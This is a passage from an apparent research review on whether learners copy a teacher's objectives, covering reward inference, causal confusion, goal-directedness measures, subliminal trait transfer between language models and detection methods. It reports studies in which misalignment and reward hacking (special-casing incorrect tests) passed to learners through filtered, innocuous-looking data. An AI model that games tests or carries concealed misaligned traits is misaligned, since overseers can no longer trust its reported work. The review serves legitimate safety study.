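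Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule these explanations out, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any complete explanation must be able to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy. The first two explanations above add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds very little, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one.

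Someone who tries to serve an inferred reward may therefore do great harm. Without assumptions about the planner, any course of action might fall short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Observing more environments need not reduce this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity in the blocked-route example. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer must assume something that behaviour alone cannot establish, such as which kinds of mistake are plausible.

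Anyone can read Stockfish's source code, in which checkmate has the best score and the search looks for high scores. A learner trained only on the moves does not see that code. The theorem does not imply that this learner will lack an objective, because it limits only what an observer can infer from behaviour, whatever the network computes to produce it. The shortest description of Stockfish's policy may well include a search and a score for winning, even if someone labels the whole thing a planner and sets the reward to zero.

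A learner may not need to know the demonstrator's reward to do as well as the demonstrator. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a method for obtaining as much reward as the demonstrator without matching the probabilities of its actions. The method assumes only that the true reward belongs to a known class. The reward it constructs along the way is not the true one and does not explain the demonstrator's behaviour.

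### Copying the wrong cause

A learner can also predict a teacher's actions from something that did not cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can achieve a low loss by braking when the light is on, without responding to pedestrians. When it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may never brake at all. A network trained with the dashboard hidden drives better, even though it has less information.

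The paper reproduced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the teacher's previous action to the learner's input, shown in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. In Pong, this lowered the network's loss on new recordings of the teacher but also lowered its score when it played. The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a realistic video game. Networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834, compared with 0.989 for networks that did not. But they drove only 145 units of distance versus 269, and had 6.5 collisions versus 3.4.

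*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also proposes a remedy. If each of n features might cause the teacher's actions, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. The researchers trained one network that can act on any of these sets, then looked for the right one. Recordings alone usually cannot identify it because the light and the braking always occur together in them. The researchers therefore either asked the teacher what it would do in situations where the sets led to different actions, or let the network act and measured its reward.

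Later work addresses more specific cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses learners that repeat the previous action, a common problem when the input includes recent history. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues identify misleading features by varying only each episode's starting state, so the method needs neither the teacher's answers nor its rewards.

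The opposite problem arises when the teacher acts on information that the learner cannot see. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that cloning can match the teacher's performance if there is no unobserved confounding, meaning no hidden factor affects both the actions and the results. ChessBench nearly meets this condition because Stockfish evaluated each position on its own and the network sees almost everything that matters to the evaluation. A small exception is that Ruoss and colleagues did not clear Stockfish's memory between moves from the same position, so it evaluated the first moves slightly less accurately.

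The ChessBench networks also cannot repeat their previous move, since they do not see it, but they can still rely on features that only correlate with good moves. For example, their input includes the move number, which roughly indicates the stage of the game but does not affect which move is best. Researchers could change only that number and see whether the network chooses a different move. In Leela's network, an irrelevant pawn lowered the probability of an immediate checkmate, so chess networks may depend on the wrong features.

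Causal confusion makes it harder to infer an objective from behaviour. In the recordings, a network that brakes in response to the light looks as if it is trying to avoid pedestrians. The difference appears only when the network's own actions affect its inputs. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists this kind of input shift among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies.

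### What counts as having an objective

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as having goals when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, which he called taking the intentional stance. By this standard, in most positions the ChessBench player has the objective of winning, because we can predict many of its moves by assuming that it is trying to win. This assumption works less well in won positions, where it is more useful to know that the program picks the move with the highest predicted win percentage.

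Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object to a formal version of this approach because it considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is ideal for blocking the flow of water, but that is not its aim. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. The rock is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

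In the main example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side the rest of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, choosing right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it and choosing left gives it 30%. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse switches to the left, that is evidence that it chose a side in order to get the cheese.

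A thermostat fails this test. It responds to an open window because its sensor registers the cold, but it would still turn the heater on in cold weather if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies learned through reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen, so it generally isn't an agent, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

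Stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check, is a draw. If it counted as a win instead, the frozen ChessBench network would play exactly as before. Self-play training like Leela's would produce a different player, because some of its games would have different results. Repeating the ChessBench training would change nothing unless someone first reprogrammed Stockfish for the new rule and relabelled the positions.

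Training by prediction adapts the network to the labels, even if the labels no longer lead to wins. By this definition, the process that produced the ChessBench network has the objective of winning only through Stockfish and the people who chose it as the teacher. This conclusion applies to networks that cannot learn of a change in the rules. A network that received the rules as input might adapt without retraining.

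MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea and turn it into a number. They compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that it chooses at random, and the other that it pursues a particular utility, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. The second prediction allows for mistakes. It gives action a in situation s a probability π_β(a | s) proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the expected utility and a larger β means more reliable choices. For a single choice among n actions, their measure, called MEG, is

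MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of its probabilities is −0.50. For a random choice between two directions the average is −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because β can be negative, so the measure counts consistent avoidance as equally goal-directed.

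The same calculation applies to the wandering chess player. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, ten of which are certain to win, and treat the move as a single decision. For the utility of winning, a player that always picks one of the ten scores ln 30 − ln 10, or 1.10, whether it chooses the fastest win or varies among all ten. If the utility also rewards speed, and one move wins fastest, a player that always chooses that move scores ln 30, or 3.40. The wandering player, which chooses evenly among the ten, scores at most 1.10. By this measure, the wandering player is somewhat goal-directed towards winning, but much less goal-directed towards winning quickly than the other player.

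In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid where an agent must reach a goal and avoid a cliff. They enlarged the goal area in steps and measured how goal-directed the optimal policy was each time. The score for the actual reward fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of an aim. When they instead searched over many possible utilities, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the one they had given it.

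A MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes the researchers consider. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome. A low score may just mean that the researchers did not consider the right outcome. MEG covers only the situations that the system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can score very differently if one early choice leads them into different situations.

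A perfect copy of Stockfish would have the same MEG score as Stockfish, whatever happened inside it. For Dennett, that would settle whether the copy has Stockfish's objective, but Kenton and colleagues would still ask how each system would respond if its actions had different consequences. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining a network's internal algorithms could eventually give more robust answers than examining its behaviour.

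### Cloned agents and rival goals

A direct experiment would be to train an agent on a known reward, clone its behaviour, and test the clone in situations where rival objectives would lead to different actions. No one seems to have published this exact experiment, but several studies include parts of it.

In the closest chess test, Mészáros and colleagues had their cloned network play Horde, in which Black must capture every white pawn instead of giving checkmate. According to the paper's text, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White, but the table of individual pairings allows at most 45 wins as Black, so 76 is probably the total for both colours. Even so, the network did better as Black. On Lichess, its Horde rating was higher than only 8.4% of players' ratings.

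Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network captured pieces when playing Black, which suits the new objective. Capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so the network could do this without any change of objective. Its input also didn't indicate that the objective had changed. A more informative test would need positions where habits from ordinary chess work against the new objective, and a network that receives the rules as input.

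*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has a better design for distinguishing between objectives, although it tests agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than clones. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. In one environment, a mouse receives a reward for reaching cheese. The researchers tested it on levels where the cheese and a dish were in different places, and measured how often it reached each. A mouse that often reached the dish but not the cheese had evidently kept its skill and acquired the wrong goal, whereas one that reached neither might lack skill.

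In another environment, the agent collects keys to open chests. The test levels have at most three reachable chests, so if an agent carries more than three keys, its objective probably gives keys too much weight. A chess experiment could use a similar control to test whether a clone that fails at a new objective can still carry out a plan for a competing objective.

Other studies test clones in new situations without setting one objective against another. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares cloned navigators with ones trained by reinforcement learning, using the same network design for choosing actions. The tests include new pairs of starting points and goals in familiar places, and new places. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning generalises better. But the researchers specify a goal for each trip, so the tests measure how well the clone reaches a given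 goal, not which goal it would pursue on its own.

*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) tests a learner that imitates experts with known rewards, which are simulated robots trained to run forward, jump or flip. The learner infers a goal from a demonstration, such as a position and speed for the robot's body, then pursues it using skills it learned earlier. It scored higher on the experts' own rewards than two other imitation methods. Those rewards were not for reaching particular goals, so the learner did well with a goal that only approximates the reward behind the demonstration.

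Plain cloning can pass on a teacher's objective only if that objective makes some difference to the recorded outputs. Suppose one teacher is rewarded for reaching the cheese and another for reaching the dish, and researchers record both only on levels where the cheese is on the dish. If the teachers make the same moves, the recordings are identical. Clones trained on them will differ only by chance, and what they do when the cheese and dish are apart will depend on the design of the network and its training. Any test of plain cloning would have to overcome this problem. An objective's effect on the outputs need not be obvious, however, since preferences can pass between language models through data that seem unrelated to them.

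## Traits that pass through unrelated data

A language model with a preference for owls can pass that preference to another model through lists of numbers. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it generate text on an unrelated subject, and removed anything that referred to the trait. A learner fine-tuned on the remaining text often acquired the trait anyway.

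### Preferences, misalignment and skills

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, instructed to love owls. The learner was another copy of GPT-4.1 that never saw the instruction and trained only on numbers the teacher produced. According to the news agency EFE's report on the study, *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, such learners named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Learners with misaligned teachers also became misaligned and explicitly encouraged crime and violence, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

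Computer code and written-out reasoning can also carry traits, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. All these traits are tendencies in a model's answers, and the tests did not cover objectives that would adapt to new circumstances.

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and learner came from the same model. It also required training, since putting the teacher's examples in a model's prompt did not pass on the trait. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar gap between training and prompting for skills. Its learners were trained on filtered data and acquired letter counting and an arbitrary rule, computed by a small random network, for turning four integers into four others. The researchers also described the integer rule to the original model and showed it up to 128 worked examples. With every prompt they tried, the model's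 errors were larger than if it had always guessed the average answer. The learners therefore got more from training on indirect evidence than the original model got from direct evidence in its prompt.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains how training on any inputs can move a learner towards its teacher. Suppose both start from the weights θ, and the teacher's training has moved its weights by d. Let f be the network's outputs on some inputs, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes for a small change in each weight. If d is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

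f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd.

The learner minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start that difference is −Jd, so the gradient is −JᵀJd, and one step with learning rate η moves the learner's weights by

ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of this step with d shows whether the learner is moving in the teacher's direction:

d · ηJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The component of the learner's step along d, the change in the teacher's parameters, is never negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on these inputs unchanged. This holds whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher took one small gradient step that reduced its loss on questions about owls, then d points directly down the slope of that loss, so the learner's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged, even if the inputs are requests for numbers.

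A network with only two weights, a and b, shows why the learner's starting weights matter. The network outputs a + b when asked for a number and b when asked about owls. The teacher and the learner both start with a = b = 0. Training raises the teacher's b to 1, so the teacher outputs 1 in both cases. The learner then trains only on the teacher's response to the request for a number. Each step changes a and b equally, so training ends at a = b = 0.5, and the learner's output about owls rises from 0 to 0.5, closer to the teacher's. A learner that starts at a = 3 and b = 0 also learns to match the teacher's number exactly, but it ends at a = 2 and b = −1, so its output about owls falls from 0 to −1, further from the teacher's.

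The theorem assumes that the teacher and learner share a design and starting weights, that the teacher has not moved far from those weights, and that the learner takes one small step of ordinary gradient descent. It guarantees that this step goes at least partly in the direction the teacher moved, but not how far. A step almost at right angles to the teacher's would satisfy the theorem while transferring hardly anything.

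Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the starting weights in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They trained a small network, the teacher, to classify handwritten digits. The teacher also had extra outputs with no assigned meaning, which were not used in its training. Learning to classify digits still changed those outputs, because they depend on the same hidden layer as the answers. They then trained a second network, the learner, only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The learner classified 75% of real digits correctly if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher, but only about 10%, or chance level, if it had not.

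Li and colleagues extend the argument to real training, which takes many steps. One part of each update keeps the form that can't point away from the teacher. They treat the other parts, which come from changes in the Jacobian and from other training examples, as noise that averages out. Measurements by Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, are consistent with this account. In a similar digit experiment, the learner's updates pointed towards better classification on 78% of steps, but only slightly. The cosine between the learner's training gradient and the classification gradient averaged 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The learners still reached an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

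### Which numbers carry the trait

The theorem does not identify which part of the data matters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early hypothesis by Zur and colleagues, called token entanglement. A language model has more tokens than internal dimensions, so making "owl" more probable may unavoidably make an unrelated number such as "087" more probable too. Training on "087" would then make "owl" more probable.

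*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposes a related cause, the overlap between concepts inside a network that has more concepts than dimensions. In two toy models, suppressing this overlap also suppressed subliminal learning. In a language model, however, the features newly activated by a biased teacher's numbers were no more likely to be related to animals than those activated by ordinary numbers.

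Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still passed to learners when the data contained no entangled numbers. They pointed instead to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. Training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) confirms that the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens. For each token in an owl-loving teacher's sequences, it compares the probability under owl-loving instructions with the probability under neutral ones. On average, five tokens per sequence accounted for 67% of the total difference.

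The order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others. Shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by comparing the teacher to a random network, which turns a preference into numbers arbitrarily. Only a learner with the same arbitrary connections could recover the preference from the numbers, and even a slight change to the data would prevent this.

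That explanation is too strict for some smaller models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then built new sequences by drawing each number independently at those frequencies. These sequences retained 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million weights and 5–36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. A learner can evidently pick up a preference from number frequencies alone, though larger models may depend more on the numbers' order.

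### A steering vector or an artifact of low-rank training

Two papers from June 2026 disagree about how much the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, to produce

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

The number α sets the strength of the change, and the rank r limits its complexity. For a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, LoRA at rank 8 trains 57,344 numbers, while full fine-tuning trains all 12.8 million.

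Blank and colleagues argue that the learner acquires a steering vector, which shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations, as Karvonen's skill vector did in chess. They computed such a vector as the average difference between a Qwen model's activations with and without an instruction to love cats. When they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote its numbers, its learners acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the instruction, that model's numbers passed on the preference. Fine-tuning produced a similar vector in the learner, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the learned behaviour.

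The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Steering did not make the Qwen model favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and its learners did not acquire those preferences either. Learners could also acquire random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on what they wrote. On this account, a vector that represents liking cats also affects the numbers a model writes, as a side effect. A learner that shares the teacher's weights can reproduce that effect by acquiring the vector, and it then acquires the liking for cats too.

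Nief and colleagues regard this transfer as a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their tests, the effect was weak at low ranks, strongest at middle ranks and weak again at high ones. It peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and rank 64 for owls, and full fine-tuning produced no effect. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation, which by default identified the model as Qwen. A learner trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves named the wolf 50% of the time with that instruction, but only 13% without it. Applying LoRA's changes only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, while applying them everywhere else did not.

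Both papers imply that ordinary training of all the weights should transfer little or nothing. Blank and colleagues found no new preference after full fine-tuning in three models. They also reported that plain gradient descent failed even with LoRA, which they attribute to a few LoRA weights whose very large gradients outweigh the weak but consistent push towards the vector. Adam, the usual optimiser, avoids this problem by scaling each weight's step separately.

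Later experiments contradict this implication. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, used the same Qwen model but chose the best learning rate for each rank. Low ranks then acquired the cat preference from 10,000 examples, and the peak at middle ranks disappeared. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed with that much data, but every LoRA rank acquired the preference with 250,000 examples, and full fine-tuning came close to the same level as its data grew towards a million. Repeating the 10,000 examples up to 40 times was less effective than two passes through 25,800 different ones. If the trait depends on rare divergence tokens, new sequences would help by supplying more of them.

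Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer in a Pythia model by combining full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, so transfer doesn't generally require LoRA or Adam. The failures in the June papers therefore reflect their particular training settings. The steering vector is still a good explanation of transfer in the low-rank experiments, although it doesn't account for the whole effect. The finding that the opening instruction matters also stands, since Feng varied the rank, learning rate and data but not that instruction. A developer who asks a model about its favourite animal under one instruction could miss a preference that appears under another.

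### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues ran the largest test of shared starting weights. They used Pythia models whose developers had varied the random weights at the start of pretraining, the order of the training text, or both. They retrained some of the models after finding that the published versions did not really differ in their starting weights. A learner counted as a clear success if it gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any learner whose teacher had no favourite did. The table also gives the median rise in that probability among the successes.

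| Teacher and learner | Clear successes | Median rise, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in design | 14% | 2.5 |

Even in the last four rows, transfer succeeded far more often than chance would predict. Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, although earlier failures had suggested that it might. Shared weights did help in the Pythia models, where preferences transferred more easily between two models that started from the same random weights, even when they were trained on text in a different order. In the OLMo models, sharing the starting weights gave no clear advantage. The strongest results between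 different Pythia models tended to follow long fine-tuning that damaged the learner's general command of language, so they may overstate what would happen in practice.

Blank and colleagues found no transfer between larger models. A Qwen learner trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named the cat 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo also made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which suggests that the two models do not share side effects.

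Ordinary prose can carry preferences between model families more easily than lists of numbers can. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes normal-looking text that passed on positive feelings about subjects including Catholicism, New York City and Stalin. Prose can express an attitude indirectly in many more ways, so a different model may be able to recognise it.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which trained the learner to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Neither the prompts nor the learner's text mentioned the preferred animal, but the teacher assigned some probability to animal names. When the experiment used only the teacher's ten most probable tokens at each point, excluding animal names greatly reduced the effect. Similarly, Hinton and colleagues' learner came to recognise the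 digit 3, which it had never seen, from the small probabilities its teacher assigned to "3".

### Honest answers from a teacher told to cheat

Developers often filter a teacher's outputs for good behaviour before training a learner on them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) shows that a bad tendency can survive this filtering. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each came with one incorrect test. A program could pass every test only by special-casing the incorrect one, and the researchers counted doing so as a hack.

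In one experiment, researchers made a teacher by instructing a model to pass the tests even if that required a special case. The teacher hacked 28% of the time. They generated ten answers to each problem with it, selected honest ones, and checked them with a language model and partly by hand. They then fine-tuned the original model on the remaining 146 answers, without the instruction. On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. When they kept the instruction in the training data, the fine-tuned model hacked less often than before.

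The answers included written reasoning, which probably explains much of the result. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as incorrect. One passage raised the option of working around the incorrect expectations but ended with a decision to write the correct program first. Training on such passages without the instruction teaches a model to reason about passing tests even when nobody has asked it to, and on another problem that reasoning may lead to a workaround.

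To check whether the effect was subliminal, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The researchers expected a subliminal effect to stay within a single model, so they concluded that this one was not purely subliminal. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken that inference, but the talk of tests in the reasoning also supports the conclusion. Several readers proposed training on the programs without the reasoning, and two of them predicted that little or none of the effect would remain.

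Alex Turner, who supervised the work, took the result as evidence that training strengthens the computations that led to an output, not just the output. A commenter replied that this combines two claims. Training on a written line of reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely. But the gradient points toward whatever change most easily makes the same words more probable, which could strengthen a different computation from the one that produced them. The experiment supports the first claim but does not test whether training strengthens the original computation.

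### What the data leave open

Nief and colleagues point out that a learner could match a teacher's numbers just by memorising how often each one occurs. It could also match them by acquiring the preference that influenced them. Two learners that did this differently might predict the numbers equally well but give different answers to a question about animals. Because both solutions can fit the data, which one a learner reaches depends partly on its starting weights, the learning rate, the rank and the amount of data.

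The view that a learner models only the data distribution is therefore an even worse guide to how it behaves on new inputs. Reizinger and colleagues' networks extended a rule that was visible in their data, but the numbers generated by a model that prefers owls contain nothing a reader would connect with owls.

Byrnes's view that desires carry over because they underlie the copied behaviour has some support here, since the teacher's preference did influence its choice of numbers. But whether the preference carries over depends on whether the learner's own weights connect those numbers with the same preference, so two learners trained on identical behaviour can differ in what they acquire.

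### Learners that start from random weights

Almost all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning models that already represented owls and cats. The networks trained on Stockfish's labels started from random weights, and their teacher was a search program with a much smaller network of another design. The theorem does not apply to these networks because they share no starting point with their teacher.

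The digit experiments started from random weights, but transfer required both networks to start from the same ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found a similar dependence in *Dataset Distillation* (2018), where they designed small sets of artificial training images. Images optimised for one set of random weights often looked like noise and worked poorly with other weights. Images optimised over many sets of random weights also worked with new ones, so data can carry information to a network whose starting weights were not used to design it. But those images were deliberately optimised to do this, and a teacher's ordinary outputs are not.

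Tang and colleagues come closest to testing pretraining itself. They fine-tuned versions of Pythia saved at different points in its 143,000 steps of pretraining. In on-policy distillation, learners saved at step 1,000 acquired almost no preference, while those saved at step 4,000 acquired a measurable one. A learner saved at step 2,000 acquired almost nothing from later teachers with strong preferences. Teachers saved at step 2,000 could pass their preferences to later learners, so the limit was the early model's ability to acquire a preference. When the training data were lists of numbers, transfer stayed weak until much later in pretraining, then rose sharply at a point that varied between models.

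These results suggest that a network has to learn a good deal from its main training data before unrelated data can give it a preference. A learner trained from random weights on a single teacher's outputs might reach that point partway through training and then begin to acquire the teacher's traits. Tang and colleagues did not test this, because all their learners had been pretrained on ordinary text. No one seems to have taken a teacher with a known trait, removed all visible signs of the trait from its outputs, pretrained a language model entirely on those outputs, and then looked for the trait in that model.

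## How transfer is detected

Researchers need separate tests for whether a learner acquired its teacher's skill, whether it acquired the teacher's behavioral tendencies, and whether it trained on that teacher's outputs at all. A learner can show traces of its teacher without having the teacher's skill, as with the language models that picked up ChatGPT's manner but not its accuracy. It can also acquire the skill without the behavioral tendencies.

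### Accuracy and fidelity

Ratings and puzzle scores measure a model's skill directly, but they show that the skill came from the teacher only if the model had no other source. The ChessBench networks started from random weights and learned only from Stockfish's labels, so their skill must have come through those labels. A language model usually has some of the skill before it is trained on the teacher's answers, and training on good answers from any source may add more. The fair comparison is therefore with a copy of the same model trained on the same questions with another teacher's answers.

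Fidelity looks like more specific evidence of copying. But two accurate systems often agree even if neither has learned from the other. Suppose two models answer questions with four options, have accuracies a and b, and make independent mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. They agree on a share

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / 3

of the questions. If both are right 90% of the time, they agree on 81.3%, almost entirely because both are right.

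In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) made the first careful test of whether a student model agrees with its teacher because it learned from that teacher or because both are accurate. They imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The 55% model can agree with the 95% model on at most 60% of cases, while the 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, despite not being a copy. To account for this effect of accuracy, they trained control students by the same procedure from an independent teacher and measured how often these controls agreed with the original teacher.

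Copying worked on an easy task, recognising handwritten digits. After training on enough images labelled by a teacher of the same design, a small network agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, even though the teacher was only about 85% accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a larger network agreed with a teacher of its own design less than 80% of the time, even with extra synthetic images. When the teacher averaged five networks, the best of several training recipes reached 86% agreement. The control learners often agreed with that teacher nearly as much, so a large part of the 86% reflects competence at the task.

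Some CIFAR-100 learners were more accurate than their teacher, which Stanton and colleagues point out is possible only because they didn't copy it exactly. When the teacher was a group of networks that performed much better than any single network, learners that copied it more faithfully tended to be more accurate, though the most faithful learner was not always the most accurate.

Fidelity was poor even when teacher and learner had the same design, so lack of capacity can't explain it. The main cause was that training got stuck. Learners did not match the teacher even on the images they trained on, and extending one experiment from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 raised that agreement only from 79% to 83%. The researchers then started learners from mixtures of random weights and the teacher's final weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights in the mixture, training still got stuck,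 but with 37.5% the learners agreed with the teacher almost perfectly.

CIFAR-100 students that started from the teacher's own initial weights agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights. But shared starting weights mattered a great deal in the digit experiments on subliminal learning. The results may differ because the CIFAR-100 students trained on the task itself, so they did not depend on hidden connections between unrelated outputs.

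Later work on language models also found that fidelity and skill do not always go together. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation improved learners' performance, but that this performance correlated only weakly with their agreement with the teacher, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The study measured agreement by comparing the wording and approximate meaning of responses, which is a rough measure because two correct solutions to a problem may have little wording in common.

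How often a trained model's outputs match the strong system's is a poor measure of its skill. Two of the ChessBench players chose Stockfish's move almost equally often but differed greatly in strength. Agreement also doesn't show how the model reaches its outputs. Finding that out requires methods that examine its internals, such as probing and patching.

### A controlled test for dispositions

To test whether a chess learner can acquire its teacher's attitude to risk, researchers could make two versions of Stockfish that differ only in the value of a draw. The ordinary version counts a draw as half a win, and the bold version counts it as a quarter. Given a choice between a certain draw and an attack that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses, the ordinary version takes the draw because 0.5 is more than 0.4, while the bold version attacks because 0.4 is more than 0.25.

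The researchers would record both versions' moves in the same positions and train separate learners to copy each version. The learners that copy the ordinary version are the control group, and the owl experiment used the same kind of control. An untrained network would be a bad control, because training on any chess moves changes how a network plays.

Each group needs several learners with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Results can vary widely between seeds, as they did in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment. Ten thousand moves by one learner show precisely how that learner behaves, but little about what the training usually does. The probability that all the bold learners would rank above all the controls by chance is 1 in 20 with three learners in each group and 1 in 252 with five.

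The test positions should be unlike the training data. The researchers might leave all rook endings out of the training set, for example, and test only on those. Otherwise a learner could pass by repeating responses to familiar positions.

The positions must also be ones where the rival objectives lead to different moves. If the attack wins 60% of the time, both versions of Stockfish attack, so attacking is not evidence of how a learner values a draw. If the attack wins only 10% of the time, both take the draw. Positions of this second kind are useful for checking skill, because a learner that attacks in them may have failed to see the draw.

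Varying the odds also helps separate an objective from a habit. A learner that only picked up a habit of attacking would attack too often at any odds. One that acquired the value the bold version places on a draw should switch from drawing to attacking when the chance of winning passes about 25%, while the controls should switch at about 50%. Researchers could also use a measure of goal-directedness to see which value of a draw better predicts the learner's choices. Even a clear result would not show that the learner shares the teacher's objective beyond this trade-off.

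### Asking a model about its goals

Asking a language model what it wants is an unreliable way to detect transfer, because a learner trained on a teacher's conversations learns to produce similar text, including the teacher's descriptions of itself. If an assistant often says that it cares about honesty, its learner will probably say so too, whether or not it has become more honest. And if a developer removes every such remark from the data, the learner has little reason to mention a disposition that it acquired in some other way.

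The answers also depend on the prompt, as Nief and colleagues found when they removed the opening instruction. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be unreliable. One chess-playing language model's explanations got worse while its moves improved.

Asking the model was a reasonable test in the owl experiment because the trait was a tendency to give a certain answer. An objective is expressed in choices, so a test for one has to examine what the model does, preferably when making the choice it says it would make means giving up something else it tends to pursue.

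### Shared errors

A model's mistakes are better evidence of its origin than its correct answers, because every competent model gives the correct answers. Examiners likewise suspect copying when two candidates give the same strange wrong answer.

Suppose a suspected learner and teacher are both wrong on 80 questions, each with three wrong options. If they chose among the wrong options independently and at random, they would give the same wrong answer on 80/3, or about 27, of the questions. The standard deviation of that number is

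√(80 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 4.2.

If they match on 60, the result is (60 − 26.7) / 4.2 ≈ 7.9 standard deviations above chance, which is too far to be a coincidence.

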